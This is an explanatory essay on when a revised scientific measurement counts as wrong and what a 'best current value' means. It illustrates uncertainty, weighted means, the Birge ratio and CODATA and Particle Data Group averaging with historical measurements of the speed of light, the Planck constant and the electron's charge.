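# Whether a Revised Scientific Value Was Wrong, and What "Best Current Measurement" Means

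## What it can mean to say that a measured value was wrong

Scientists publish measured values, such as the mass of a particle or the age of a rock, with an uncertainty after a ± sign, and they expect to revise many of them. After a revision, some people call the old value wrong. Others reply that it was the best current value, meaning the estimate best supported by the evidence available at that date, and that a better estimate does not make it a mistake. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of science and of metrology, the science of measurement. It arises partly because "wrong" can apply to several different things about one published number.

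Suppose a laboratory weighs a metal block and reports a mass of 100.0 g with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 g. Another laboratory later weighs the same block on a better balance and gets 100.3 g with a standard uncertainty of 0.02 g. Was the first laboratory's value wrong?

### The basic terms, applied to the block

The usual definitions come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations that publishes a vocabulary of measurement and a guide to uncertainty. The measurand is the quantity the laboratory intends to measure, here the mass of the block. The object on the balance may be slightly different, such as the block plus a film of oil. The vocabulary's entry for *measurand* gives the example of a steel rod whose specified length is its length at 20 °C. Someone who measures the rod at 23 °C has measured a different length and has to correct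 for the difference.

The true value is the value that the measurand has, if it has exactly one. Nobody can read it off directly. An annotation to JCGM's *true quantity value* gives two reasons: the mathematical model behind a measurement may be incorrect, and the people measuring may make mistakes. People dispute whether every measurand has a single true value, but assuming one does no harm for a solid block whose mass is measured with an uncertainty of 0.2 g.

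Error is the measured value minus the true value. If the block's mass is 100.3 g, the first laboratory's error was −0.3 g. According to JCGM's *measurement error*, an error is known only when there is a reference value of negligible uncertainty to subtract. The second weighing nearly provides one, since its uncertainty is a tenth of the first's. The same entry warns against confusing error with mistake. Practically every measurement has an error in this technical sense, so having one doesn't mean the laboratory did anything wrong.

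Standard uncertainty is the number after the ± sign, stated as one standard deviation of the values that the quantity being measured could reasonably have. It describes the state of the laboratory's knowledge, not how far the result is from the true value. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the main guide to the subject, emphasizes this distinction. A result can have a large uncertainty and still happen to lie very close to the true value, or have a small uncertainty and lie far from it.

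The usual cause in that last case is systematic error, which repeating the same measurement does not average away. If the first laboratory's balance reads 0.3 g low every time, the average of a thousand weighings will also be 0.3 g low. De Courtenay and Grégis (2017), in *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications*, point out that a constant shift like this does not show up within a single experiment, but does when someone compares the results with those from a different set-up, as the second balance allowed. A laboratory that suspects a shift can correct for it and enlarge the ± figure to cover the remaining doubt about the correction. If nobody has recognised the shift, the ± figure does not include it, but as JCGM notes, it still contributes to the error.

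The last term, fallibilism, comes from philosophy and is the view that even a well-supported claim about the world may be false. The name goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, and most philosophers who study knowledge accept some version of the view. In the block example, it means that neither laboratory can rule out a different mass, however carefully it weighs the block.

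### Five things that someone might call wrong

A report of "100.0 g, standard uncertainty 0.2 g" invites at least five separate complaints, because a reader can take at least five claims from it:

1. **The exact number.** The block's mass is 100.0 g.
2. **The interval.** The true mass lies between 99.8 g and 100.2 g, one standard uncertainty either side. A more cautious reader would take two, which gives 99.6 g to 100.4 g.
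3. **The probability.** The narrower interval has about a 68% chance of containing the true mass, and the wider one about 95%, if the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve).
4. **The best estimate.** On the evidence that the laboratory then had, no other value had better support than 100.0 g.
5. **The conduct.** The laboratory weighed, calculated and reported with proper care and honesty.

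The exact number and the interval are claims about the block, so they are wrong if they are false. A claim to have given the best estimate can be wrong in the sense that the evidence doesn't support it, and people can be at fault for careless conduct. The probability is harder to classify, for reasons that become clear from the numbers.

It is not obvious which of these claims a laboratory makes when it prints a ± figure. The 1984 edition of the international vocabulary defined uncertainty as an estimate of the range within which the true value lies, which sounds like a claim about the block. JCGM set that wording aside in its guide because true values are unknowable, and defined uncertainty by the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the quantity being measured. That sounds more like a claim about knowledge. The newer introduction to the guide, which the International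 Organization of Legal Metrology reissued as *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), refers to the true value again and defines uncertainty as the doubt about it that remains after measurement. The arithmetic is the same under all three wordings, but it is less clear that the laboratory is making the same claim.

### A small gap and a large one

To compare two results, metrologists divide the gap between them by the standard uncertainty of that gap. For independent measurements this combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squares:

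√(0.2² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.201 g

The gap between 100.0 g and 100.3 g is therefore 0.3 / 0.201, or about 1.5 combined standard uncertainties. If the errors are normally distributed and the ± figures describe them correctly, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. Nearly all of the 0.201 g comes from the first laboratory, so the comparison mainly tests that laboratory's ± figure.

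Suppose the better balance had given 101.0 g, with the same uncertainty of 0.02 g. The gap of 1.0 g would then be about 5 times the combined uncertainty of 0.201 g, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

Kacker, Kessel and Sommer (2010), in *Assessing Differences Between Results Determined According to the Guide to the Expression*, object to such odds, which treat a standard uncertainty as only the scatter that repeated measurements would show. A modern standard uncertainty also includes judgements about corrections. They prefer to call two results compatible if the ratio does not exceed an agreed threshold, conventionally 2. The choice of method makes no difference here, since 1.5 passes and 5 fails by any ordinary standard.

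Two of the five verdicts, those on the wider interval and the probability, change between the small gap and the large one.

The exact number is false in both cases. It was almost certainly false before anyone built a better balance, because a mass can take any value on a continuous scale and is very unlikely to be exactly 100.0 g. The number is still false if "100.0" means any value that rounds to 100.0, because 100.3 does not round to 100.0. But the laboratory printed a ± figure next to the number, so it can hardly have meant the number to be exact.

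Whether the interval was wrong depends on which interval the critic means. The narrower one ends at 100.2 g. A later value of 100.3 g is above that limit by five of the second laboratory's standard uncertainties, so the claim that the mass lay inside the interval was false. If the later value is 101.0 g, the claim was false by a wider margin. The wider interval extends to 100.4 g, which puts 100.3 g well inside it and 101.0 g far outside.

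One miss by 0.1 g is no evidence against the stated probability, because someone who gives a 68% chance expects to miss nearly one time in three. A laboratory whose 68% intervals never missed would be overstating its uncertainty. The large gap does not strictly refute the stated probability either, but a ± figure that was too small explains it much better than a one-in-a-million accident does. IUPAC's *metrological compatibility of measurement results* (2021), from the international union of chemists, gives two alternatives when results for a supposedly constant quantity are incompatible: either a measurement was not correct, for example because someone set its uncertainty too low, or the quantity changed between measurements. If the block had picked up 1 g of grime during the year, both laboratories could have been right when they measured it.

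The way in which a stated probability can be wrong depends on what it means. If "68%" means that the laboratory's intervals contain the true value 68 times in a hundred, a long enough record could show the claim to be false. JCGM's guide, however, interprets probability as a degree of belief. Similarly, the definition of a coverage interval published by NPL India, the country's National Physical Laboratory, ties the stated probability to "the information available". On that reading, the first laboratory's 68% may have been correct given what it knew, even if the true mass was a gram away. A critic would have to argue that the figure was unsupported. De Courtenay and Grégis call the move towards this reading an "epistemic turn" in metrology, and they oppose the part of it that treats error and accuracy as marginal.

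Whether 100.0 g was the best estimate at the time depends on the evidence available then, so neither later value can settle the question. In the case of the large gap, the first laboratory might have set its balance with a reference weight that was really 101.0 g but that a good supplier had certified as 100.0 g. If nothing the laboratory had in hand pointed to the fault, its value was badly off but still the one its evidence supported. If its logbook showed the balance reading a gram low on a check weight the week before, the evidence favoured 101.0 g and the reported value was unsupported. A gap of 5 is a good reason to ask for the logbook, but the answer depends on what the logbook records. A small gap doesn't show that the value was supported either, since the logbook might record a shift of 0.3 g that nobody corrected.

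The two values also do not show whether the work was done properly. JCGM says that measures of uncertainty are not meant to cover blunders in recording or analysing data, and that the worth of a stated uncertainty ultimately depends on the understanding, critical analysis and integrity of the people who assign it. (The 2023 introduction has "diligence" instead of "integrity".) A technician who misread a display of 100.0 as 100.3 would, by luck, have published a nearly perfect number that the measurement did not support.

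### Why "it was only tentative" does not settle the matter

A tentative claim can be just as false as a confident one. A common defence of a revised value is that nobody offered it as final, which is usually true but doesn't show that the value was correct. The certificate gave the block's mass as 100.0 g when it was 100.3 g, and stamping "provisional" on it would not have made that figure true, because its truth depends on the block's mass and not on how firmly the laboratory held the claim.

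Fallibilism sometimes serves as the philosophical version of this defence, but it doesn't support the defence, because it is a thesis about what may be false. Rescher (1998) writes in *Fallibilism* that the doctrine insists that scientific claims are tentative, not that they are false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy corrects the opposite mistake, which it finds among commentators on science, of calling scientific theories fallible "and therefore false". So calling a value provisional doesn't settle whether it was false, and both critics and defenders have to look at the evidence about the block.

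Well-supported results are quite often false. *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (Norton 2025), a draft book chapter, describes the history of science as a series of stages. At each stage, experience strongly supports the results, but some are false and nobody can yet tell which. Scientists later correct the false ones, and those corrections are open to correction too. Norton proposes counting strongly supported results as scientific knowledge without requiring them to be true, since evidence is our only access to whether they are true. Yet he still calls the overturned results false. His account also applies to the second weighing, on the better balance, which is itself fallible, so the verdict that 100.0 g was false is only as secure as that weighing.

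The word "tentative" does matter for some other senses of "wrong" on the list. A laboratory that stated its doubts openly is harder to accuse of carelessness. It may also have claimed less. If it asserted only that the mass was probably within 0.2 g of 100.0 g, a later value of 100.3 g does not contradict it. But this defence depends on what the laboratory asserted, so someone has to work out what that was.

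There are four views on what to call wrong when a value is revised. The first is that a false value was wrong even if the evidence for it was good, though good evidence excuses the laboratory. The second is that values are wrong by degrees, so 100.0 g was slightly wrong and 99 g would have been more wrong. The third judges a value by the evidence of its time, so 100.0 g was not wrong unless evidence available to the laboratory then counted against it. The fourth is that scientists publish values so that others can find the errors in them, so the concern is a report too vague for a second weighing to expose the 0.3 g error.

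## How a best current value is calculated

The metal block had only two weighings, and the second was so much more precise that nobody would need to average them. Most physical constants have several measurements of comparable quality that do not quite agree. A reviewer or committee therefore derives one value from all the measurements accepted at a given date, which physicists call a recommended value. The reviewer collects the measurements, corrects old ones where later knowledge allows, tests whether they agree, decides whether to keep them all, and computes a value with an uncertainty.

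Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, began calculating best current values systematically in 1929 with a review of thirty-one constants. The first was the speed of light, a convenient example because Birge considered only three measurements and they conflicted.

### Collecting and correcting the measurements

*Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) describes the three measurements, which used quite different methods. Albert Michelson measured the speed of light directly with a rotating mirror. Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey, at the US National Bureau of Standards, measured an electric charge in two systems of units then in use. According to electromagnetic theory, the ratio of the two results equals the speed of light. Jean Mercier, in Paris, set up standing electrical waves in a pair of copper wires and measured their wavelength and frequency, which together give their speed.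 The waves would travel at the speed of light if the wires conducted perfectly, so Mercier corrected for the copper's imperfect conductivity.

Birge corrected the published numbers before using them. Bokulich and Bocchi recount in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* that Rosa and Dorsey had reported 299,710 km/s, close to Mercier's 299,700. But they had used the international ohm, which differs slightly from the absolute ohm that the calculation required, and converting it raised their result to 299,790. Birge also replaced their ±30, which was a maximum error, with ±10. After these corrections, Mercier's result looked like the outlier instead of Michelson's 299,796.

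Birge's ± figures are probable errors, meaning that the actual error is as likely to be larger than the figure as smaller. If the errors are normally distributed, multiplying a probable error by about 1.48 gives the standard uncertainty.

| Measurement | Value (km/s) | Probable error | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson | 299,796 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Rosa and Dorsey | 299,790 | 10 | 14.8 |
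| Mercier | 299,700 | 30 | 44.5 |

### The weighted mean

A plain average would treat Mercier's result as equal to Michelson's, although its uncertainty is more than seven times as large. A better average gives more weight to the more precise results. To see how much more, take only Michelson's result and Rosa and Dorsey's, and give them weights *a* and 1 − *a*. If their errors are independent, the square of the standard uncertainty of the average is

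*a*² × 5.9² + (1 − *a*)² × 14.8²

This is smallest when *a* = 14.8² / (5.9² + 14.8²), or about 0.86. The same reasoning for any number of results makes each weight proportional to 1/u², where u is that result's standard uncertainty. The weighted mean and its own uncertainty are then

mean = Σ(xᵢ/uᵢ²) / Σ(1/uᵢ²)

u(mean) = 1 / √Σ(1/uᵢ²)

In the weighted mean of all three measurements, Michelson's gets 85% of the weight, Rosa and Dorsey's 14% and Mercier's 1.5%. The mean is 299,793.7 km/s, with a standard uncertainty of 5.5 km/s. Without Mercier's measurement, the mean is 299,795.2 km/s and the uncertainty is still 5.5 km/s to one decimal place.

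Dropping a result that is nearly 100 km/s away from the others has no visible effect on the uncertainty because the formula for u(mean) uses only the stated uncertainties, not the measured values. If Mercier had reported 200,000 ± 30 km/s, the mean would have moved by about 1,500 km/s, but the formula would still have given an uncertainty of 5.5 km/s.

So the formula can be trusted only if the stated uncertainties are right. Grégis writes that a weighted average is legitimate only if we assume that no unknown systematic error affects the results that go into it. If Michelson's apparatus had read 20 km/s too high and no one had noticed, the mean of all three results would have been 17 km/s too high, about three times its stated uncertainty.

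### The Birge ratio

One partial check on the stated uncertainties is to compare them with the actual scatter of the results. The usual measure of scatter is chi-squared, which adds up the squared distance of each result from the mean, in units of that result's own uncertainty:

χ² = Σ (xᵢ − mean)² / uᵢ²

If the stated uncertainties are right, χ² should be roughly equal to the number of degrees of freedom. For N measurements of one quantity this is N − 1, because the mean comes from the same data. The Birge ratio is the square root of the comparison:

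Birge ratio = √(χ² / (N − 1))

A ratio near 1 means the results scatter about as much as expected. For the three measurements of the speed of light, χ² is 4.65, of which Mercier's result contributes 4.4, and the Birge ratio is √(4.65/2), or about 1.5. Without Mercier's result, the ratio is 0.4. Birge's original ± figures are probable errors, and using them without conversion would give a ratio of 2.3, making the conflict look much worse than it was.

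Even a ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence of a problem when there are only three results, since chance alone would produce a ratio at least that large about one time in ten. The same ratio would be much stronger evidence if there were more results.

If the ratio is above 1, a common remedy is to multiply the uncertainty of the mean by it, which would raise the uncertainty from 5.5 km/s to 8.3 km/s. The mean does not change, because multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor leaves the relative weights the same. The remedy assumes that all the uncertainties were too small by the same factor, which is rarely likely but is a neutral guess when nobody knows which result is at fault.

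The ratio can reveal a systematic error only if the error makes the results disagree. If all three measurements had been 50 km/s too high, their distances from the mean would have been unchanged, and so would the ratio.

This problem affected Birge's 1929 value of the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. Results from six methods agreed so well that Birge took their weighted mean, 6.547 × 10⁻²⁷ erg seconds, with a probable error of 0.008. The value now fixed by definition is 6.626, about ten probable errors higher. All six methods relied on the same figure for the charge of the electron. *Pilgrims' Progress in Search of the Fundamental Constants* (DuMond, 1965) reports that x-ray measurements later gave a charge almost 0.6% higher than Robert Millikan's oil-drop value, and that Millikan accepted in 1936 that his value needed revising. In one of the six methods,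 the Planck constant varies as the charge to the power 5/3, so a charge that is 0.6% too low makes the constant 1% too low, which is most of the gap. Birge had allowed for the stated uncertainty of the charge, but the actual error was several times larger than anyone then suspected.

### Choosing between results or widening the uncertainty

For the speed of light, Birge dropped Mercier's result. He then judged that Rosa and Dorsey's result would barely change the average and adopted Michelson's value unchanged, 299,796 km/s with a probable error of 4 km/s.

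The statistics alone did not require Birge to drop anything. The gap between Mercier and Michelson is 96 km/s, or 2.1 times its combined standard uncertainty, just over the conventional threshold of 2. His reason was that uncertainties in the theory of waves on wires could, he thought, make Mercier's true error much larger than 30 km/s, and he added that, according to Michelson's result, it was. The doubt about the theory is a fair reason to distrust Mercier's ± figure. The comparison with Michelson is a weaker reason, because a disagreement between two results doesn't show which is wrong.

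Grégis calls this kind of choice arbitrage and contrasts it with compromise, in which the reviewer keeps the conflicting results and widens their uncertainties until they are compatible. A very cautious compromise would state a range that covers each measurement's value plus or minus its standard uncertainty. For Birge's data, that range would run from about 299,655 to 299,805 km/s, and the least precise measurement would account for most of its width.

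The astrophysicist Peter Bender proposed something in between at a conference in 1970. The reviewer would assign a probability to each explanation of a conflict (this result is wrong, that one is wrong, or the uncertainties are too small) and average the answers, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose Birge had been 90% sure that Mercier's result was the faulty one, and had given a 10% chance that Mercier was right and the other two were wrong. The average would be about 299,786 km/s, with a standard uncertainty of about 32 km/s because of the one in ten chance that the answer was off by nearly 100 km/s.

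| Treatment of the 1929 data | Value (km/s) | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson alone, as Birge chose | 299,796 | 5.9 |
| Weighted mean without Mercier | 299,795.2 | 5.5 |
| Weighted mean with Mercier | 299,793.7 | 5.5 |
| The same, widened by the Birge ratio | 299,793.7 | 8.3 |
| 10% chance that only Mercier was right | 299,786 | 32 |

The values differ by 10 km/s at most, but the largest uncertainty is nearly six times the smallest. A reviewer who drops a result and then reports ±5.5 is in effect claiming to be almost certain that dropping it was right. Birge may well have had grounds for that confidence, but his ± figure does not account for the chance that he was wrong to drop it. Physicists still disagree about how cautious such figures should be. Barry Taylor, who had carried out a major review of the constants, called widening the uncertainties "an admission of defeat".

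### How the CODATA committee does it

Since 1973, a task group of CODATA, the Committee on Data of the International Science Council, has published recommended values of the fundamental constants, and it now does so every four years. The latest set is the 2022 adjustment, which Mohr, Newell and colleagues (2024) report in full in *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*. It includes results that were available, at least as preprints, by midnight on 31 December 2022.

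The task group still has to correct or replace old data. In 2011 a team published a value for the ratio of the Planck constant to the mass of a rubidium atom. When the team later built a better version of the experiment, it found systematic effects that it had missed the first time and could not correct for in retrospect. The task group therefore dropped the 2011 value and used the team's 2020 value.

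It also left out whole classes of evidence, including measurements of the proton's radius from electron scattering. It excluded these because physicists disagree on how to analyse the data, and different methods give significantly different radii. The results were also more than ten times less precise than the alternative.

The calculation is more complicated than Birge's for the speed of light, because equations link the constants and a single measurement may affect the values of several. The method is a least-squares adjustment, which DuMond describes as a weighted average in more than one dimension. It finds the set of constants that satisfies all the accepted equations while differing as little as possible from the measurements, with each difference weighted by 1/u² as before. The 2022 adjustment fitted 79 quantities to 133 input data, leaving 54 degrees of freedom.

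At first, χ² was 109.6 and the Birge ratio was 1.42. That ratio is slightly below the one for Birge's three measurements of light, but with 54 degrees of freedom, a χ² this large has a probability of only 0.001%. Eight of the data accounted for about 70% of χ². Rather than select among the data, the task group multiplied the uncertainties in the affected groups by 1.7 or 2.5. It included data that had shown no conflict, so that the relative weights stayed the same. The final Birge ratio was 0.90.

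The task group based these factors on a long-standing rule, not on the Birge ratio. The rule is that no result may lie more than two of its own widened uncertainties from the fitted value. For the 1929 data, it would require a factor of only about 1.05, because Mercier's result lies 2.1 uncertainties from the mean of all three. The uncertainty would rise from 5.5 to 5.8 km/s.

The largest factor in the 2022 adjustment is 3.9, for the constant of gravitation, G. Sixteen measurements contribute to it, and before widening, two of them lay about 7 or 8 of their own uncertainties from the mean. *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant*, a 2026 proposal for a new measurement,

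 calls the situation "very dissatisfactory". The proposal still treats the 2022 adjustment as the most recent one.

Statisticians have criticised the two-uncertainty rule. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) points out that with sixteen mutually consistent results, there is a 53% chance that at least one will break the rule by luck. The rule therefore tends to make the widening factors too large. For G the excess seems to be small. The Birge ratio was 0.93 after the uncertainties were widened by a factor of 3.9, so it must have been about 3.6 before. Scaling by the Birge ratio would have widened them by about 3.6 instead of 3.9.

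### How the Particle Data Group does it

The Particle Data Group is an international collaboration that compiles measured properties of particles in the *Review of Particle Physics*. The latest edition is by Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Reviews, Tables & Plots*. The Particle Data Group's *Introduction* (2024) to the previous printed edition describes the averaging procedure in detail.

The group draws on different evidence from CODATA because, with very few exceptions, it does not use preprints. It also leaves out some published measurements, for reasons such as no stated error, a questionable assumption or a clear conflict with results that appear more reliable. It acknowledges that the criterion for "more reliable" is sometimes quite subjective. The group makes a similar judgement about which particles are well enough established to appear in the main tables, and the 2026 edition's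 highlights include recently observed states that now qualify.

For the measurements that remain, the group computes the weighted mean and then χ²/(N − 1), the square of the Birge ratio. If χ²/(N − 1) is 1 or less and there are no known problems, the group accepts the result. If it is somewhat above 1, the group multiplies the uncertainty of the mean by the Birge ratio, which it calls the scale factor S, and prints S beside the value as a warning. If it is very large, the group may give no average, or may give one and make an educated guess at its uncertainty.

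Suppose two results conflict badly, with a distance d between them and an uncertainty u on each. Their mean has uncertainty u/√2, and the Birge ratio is d/(√2 u). Scaling multiplies the two, which gives d/2, so the widened range reaches from one result to the other and does not depend on u.

As an exception, when results differ greatly in precision, the group computes S only from measurements with an uncertainty below 3√N times that of the mean. For the 1929 data the limit would be about 28 km/s. Mercier's result, with an uncertainty of 44.5 km/s, would stay in the mean but not count towards S, so the answer would be 299,793.7 ± 5.5 km/s, with no widening of the uncertainty. The group says it more often excludes such imprecise measurements, which would leave the same measurements Birge selected, though for a different reason.

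The group does not claim that any formula can settle whether the outlying result or the main cluster is wrong. It cites a study by Taylor, which found that it is not unusual for the main cluster to be wrong and that the initial choice of data matters more than the averaging method. The 1929 example only partly fits this finding, because keeping or dropping Mercier hardly changes the value, but the treatment of the conflict changes the uncertainty considerably.

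### What "best" can mean

Someone who calls a value the best current one may mean that it is the most precise single result, which in 1929 was Michelson's. But "most precise" refers to the stated uncertainty, which may be too small. One of the sixteen measurements of G, published in 2018, is 6.674484 × 10⁻¹¹ in SI units, with an uncertainty of 0.000077. The recommended value is 6.67430 with an uncertainty of 0.00015, about twice as large. Preferring the single result for its smaller uncertainty would be a mistake, because the conflict among the sixteen is evidence that at least some of their stated uncertainties are too small.

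"Best" can also mean the value with the least expected error, given all the data. This is the weighted mean if the stated uncertainties are right and the errors are independent. For 1929 it is 299,795.2 or 299,793.7 km/s, depending on whether one trusts Mercier's stated uncertainty. The value with the least expected error may not have the least actual error. The speed of light is now fixed at 299,792.458 km/s, and the closest candidate in the table above is the mean that includes Mercier's result, the least accurate of the three. That closeness was luck, so it is no reason to think Birge should have kept Mercier's result.

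In a third sense, the best value is the one that scientists have agreed to use. Bokulich and Bocchi describe how physicists in the 1920s used inconsistent values of the same constants, which made results hard to compare between laboratories. A common value solves that problem even if another value has a slightly lower expected error. Birge chose Michelson's round figure over a mean 0.8 km/s lower, which did no harm to anyone who needed a shared number.

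An agreed value can also be out of date. Mohr and colleagues note that after the 2022 adjustment closed, a new measurement of the mass of the helium nucleus differed from the recommended value by three standard uncertainties. The recommended value remains the agreed one until the next adjustment, but a physicist who wants the smallest expected error for that mass has to take the new measurement into account now.

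All three senses of "best" depend on a date and a body of data. Birge wrote in 1929 that "the most probable value of to-day is not that of to-morrow". Between the 2018 and 2022 adjustments, the recommended value of the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force, fell by 4.5 times its 2018 uncertainty. The value of G did not change, because nobody had produced a new measurement good enough to include. The 2018 figure for the fine-structure constant is no longer the best in any of the three senses. Whether it was the best at the end of 2018 depends on the measurements that existed then, including the rubidium result whose faults became known two years later, and on how the task group treated them.

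## The view that a false value was wrong however good the evidence

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching small charged drops of oil fall and rise between two metal plates. From a drop's speeds with and without an electric field between the plates, he calculated the force of the field on the drop, then divided it by the field's strength to get the drop's charge. The charges were whole multiples of one smallest charge, that of a single electron. *Rescuing the Assertability of Measurement Reports* (Shaffer 2018) gives Millikan's result as 1.5924 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, with an uncertainty of 0.0017 × 10⁻¹⁹. The present value, which metrologists fixed in 2019 to agree with the best measurements, is 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹. Millikan's figure was too low by nearly six times its stated uncertainty.

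According to the first of the four views, Millikan's value was wrong on the day he published it, and it would have been wrong even if his work had been faultless and no physicist alive could have done better. The argument has two premises:

1. By publishing the value, Millikan made a claim about the world, namely that the electron's charge was 1.5924 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, give or take the stated uncertainty.
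2. The electron's charge was not in that range.

A claim about the world is wrong if the world is not that way, so Millikan's claim was wrong. Neither premise mentions his evidence.

### What a ± figure meant in 1984

The first premise needs support, because a scientist might publish a number without claiming that it is true. Some support comes from what Grégis describes as the traditional account of measurement, in which uncertainty is the scientist's evaluation of the error. The international vocabulary followed this account in 1984 when it defined uncertainty as an estimate of the range that contains the true value. Anyone who reports an uncertainty in this sense makes a claim about the quantity, and the claim is false if the true value is outside the range.

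JCGM later replaced this definition, but its guide keeps parts of the traditional account. The guide still describes the 1984 concept as valid, as an ideal. It avoids the phrase "true value" partly because it treats "true" as redundant, since the true value of a measurand is its value. It also says that a result is still "in error" after correction.

One sentence in the guide suggests otherwise. It describes uncertainty as an estimate of how near the result is likely to be to the best value consistent with present knowledge, and that best value may not be near the value of the measurand. Grégis proposes a similar reading, in which the uncertainty expresses what the experimenter should believe if no unknown error remained. His example is the OPERA collaboration, which announced in 2011 that it might have observed neutrinos travelling faster than light. The stated uncertainty was very small,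 but many physicists, including some members of the collaboration, did not believe the result. A year later they learned that it came from faults in the experiment. If OPERA meant only that neutrinos are this fast provided it had overlooked nothing, the discovery of the faults did not make its claim false.

This conditional reading suits OPERA, but it would make many other measurements nearly useless. Grégis himself mentions people who must judge whether water is toxic or whether an aircraft wing will hold. Those judging the wing need to know how strong it is, and knowing how strong it would be if the testers had overlooked nothing doesn't help them much. A laboratory that supplies a value for this purpose is making a claim about the wing. So the first premise holds for many published values, though perhaps not for all.

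### Why the date makes no difference

As far as physicists can tell, electrons had the same charge in Millikan's laboratory as they have now. So if the claim that the charge is within 0.0017 of 1.5924 is false today, it was false then too. The physicists who revised the figure in the 1930s discovered an error that had been in it from the start.

In the 1960 lecture *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, the philosopher Karl Popper explains the point by contrasting statements of fact with words. A word gets its meaning from people's decisions and habits, so it must have had a proper meaning as soon as anyone understood it. But a statement of fact may have been false when someone first made it, whatever its origin. So a value may be false even if it came from an excellent laboratory, though that origin is a reason to believe it.

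Some quantities change, such as the mass of a block that picks up grime. A claim about such a quantity needs a date. If the block had a mass of 100.0 g in May, it will always be true that it had that mass in May, even if it is heavier in June.

People sometimes speak as if truths expired. The historian of science Daston (2023), in *What Is Scientific Truth*, describes scientific truth as dynamic, more like a river than like Plato's eternal forms, and asks how today's truths could be tomorrow's errors. According to *The Role of Errors in Fallibilist Theories of Knowledge* (2023), fallibilists think we hold "temporary truths" until better candidates replace them. If a "truth" is something that scientists accept, both descriptions are accurate and consistent with the view. But if a truth is something that is actually so, Millikan's figure for the electron's charge could have been true and then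 expired only if the charge itself rose by 0.6% in the 1930s, when physicists stopped accepting the figure.

The way scientists explain errors also fits this view. Birge's 1929 value of the Planck constant was too low because it depended on Millikan's value for the electron's charge, which turned out to be too low. That explanation would make no sense if Millikan's value had been true in 1929.

### What fallibilists think we may be mistaken about

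Fallibilism supports the second premise. Popper, a fallibilist, argues that the idea of error involves the idea of objective truth as the standard we may fall short of. "We may be mistaken about the electron's charge" means that the charge may not be what we think it is. The warning would be meaningless if there were no fact about the charge to get wrong.

The warning "we may be mistaken" means that a value may be false, and not only that scientists may change their minds about it. Suppose a war had ended all research on electrons in 1930. Nobody would ever have revised Millikan's value, but the charge would still have been 0.6% higher than the textbooks gave, and calculations that used the textbook value would have been off. A physicist who said "we may be mistaken" in 1930 would therefore have had something to worry about, even though no revision would ever have come.

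A fallibilist also cannot easily say that a correct value is just the one best supported at the time. A laboratory could then be mistaken about the charge only by misjudging its own evidence, but fallibilists believe that people can judge their evidence correctly and still be mistaken.

### Being wrong without being at fault

To many people "wrong" sounds like an accusation, which seems unfair to someone who did excellent work. Popper traces the link between error and blame to a doctrine he finds in Francis Bacon and René Descartes, that the truth is plain to anyone who looks for it properly. On this view, every error comes from prejudice, negligence or stubbornness. Popper rejects the doctrine, partly because Descartes's physics was mistaken even though it rested only on ideas that Descartes found clear and distinct. In a 1982 lecture quoted in The Marginalian (2017), Popper adds that no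 amount of care can completely rule out a mistake.

Philosophers who study knowledge usually assume that a false belief can be justified. As Shaffer points out in *Can Knowledge Really Be Non-Factive?* (2021), Edmund Gettier relied on this assumption in his 1963 paper on the definition of knowledge. In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, including that Jones has always owned one. Jones no longer does, so Smith's belief is wrong even though it is reasonable. The laboratory that trusted a wrongly certified reference weight was in the same position when it reported 100.0 g for a 101.0 g block.

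Good evidence can therefore excuse an error, but it cannot show that there was no error to excuse.

### Knowledge requires truth

Another argument for the view starts from the premise that nobody can know something that isn't true. According to Baumann's *True Knowledge* (2021), philosophers have long treated this as a truism, although several now dispute it. The premise fits how people talk about past mistakes. A physicist in 1940 could say "we thought we knew the electron's charge", but it would be odd to say "we knew it was 1.5924, and it wasn't".

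Those who dispute the truism think that one can know something that is only approximately true, for example that light travels at 300,000 km/s. Shaffer objects that this leads to contradictions, and Baumann sets out the steps. On this view, a physicist would know that the speed is 300,000 km/s, but would also know that this is false, because the speed is slightly lower. Someone who knows two things can combine them, so the physicist would know that the speed both is and is not 300,000 km/s. One could reply that there are two kinds of knowledge, strict and approximate, which don't combine. Baumann doubts that there is an independent reason to count the approximate kind as knowledge.

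It is simpler to say the physicist knows that the speed of light is *roughly* 300,000 km/s, which is strictly true. A similar proposal in the philosophy of science is that scientists come to know the fully true proposition that a theory is approximately true. Dellsén and Norton discuss this proposal in *The Epistemic Mismatch Problem*, though they also raise a problem for it.

The argument from knowledge shows that nobody ever knew Millikan's value to be correct, so anyone who claimed to know that it was correct was mistaken. The argument can't replace the two premises, though, because a value can be correct without anyone knowing that it is. In *Margins and Errors*, Weatherson defends an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson that, because of margins of error, a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge.

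### Whether every measured value would be wrong

A measured value of a continuous quantity is almost never exactly right. If any inaccuracy makes a value wrong, then Millikan's value was wrong, but so were nearly all the better ones that followed, and we would learn almost nothing about a value by calling it wrong.

In an example from Shaffer, Jane measures a doorway as 3.5 feet wide and her couch as 4.5 feet wide, and concludes that the couch won't fit. The real widths are 3.51246 and 4.489 feet, so both of her figures are strictly false. Shaffer uses the example against Williamson, who holds that a person's evidence is only what that person knows. Jane's figures would then not be evidence, although they are excellent grounds for her conclusion. This is a problem for Williamson's account of evidence, but not for the view that false values were wrong, because someone who holds that view can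 accept that they were also good evidence.

The usual reply to the objection is that people who report measurements don't claim exact numbers. Jane claims that the doorway is 3.5 feet wide to the nearest tenth of a foot. That claim is true, and so is her claim about the couch. A scientist who prints a ± figure likewise claims a range.

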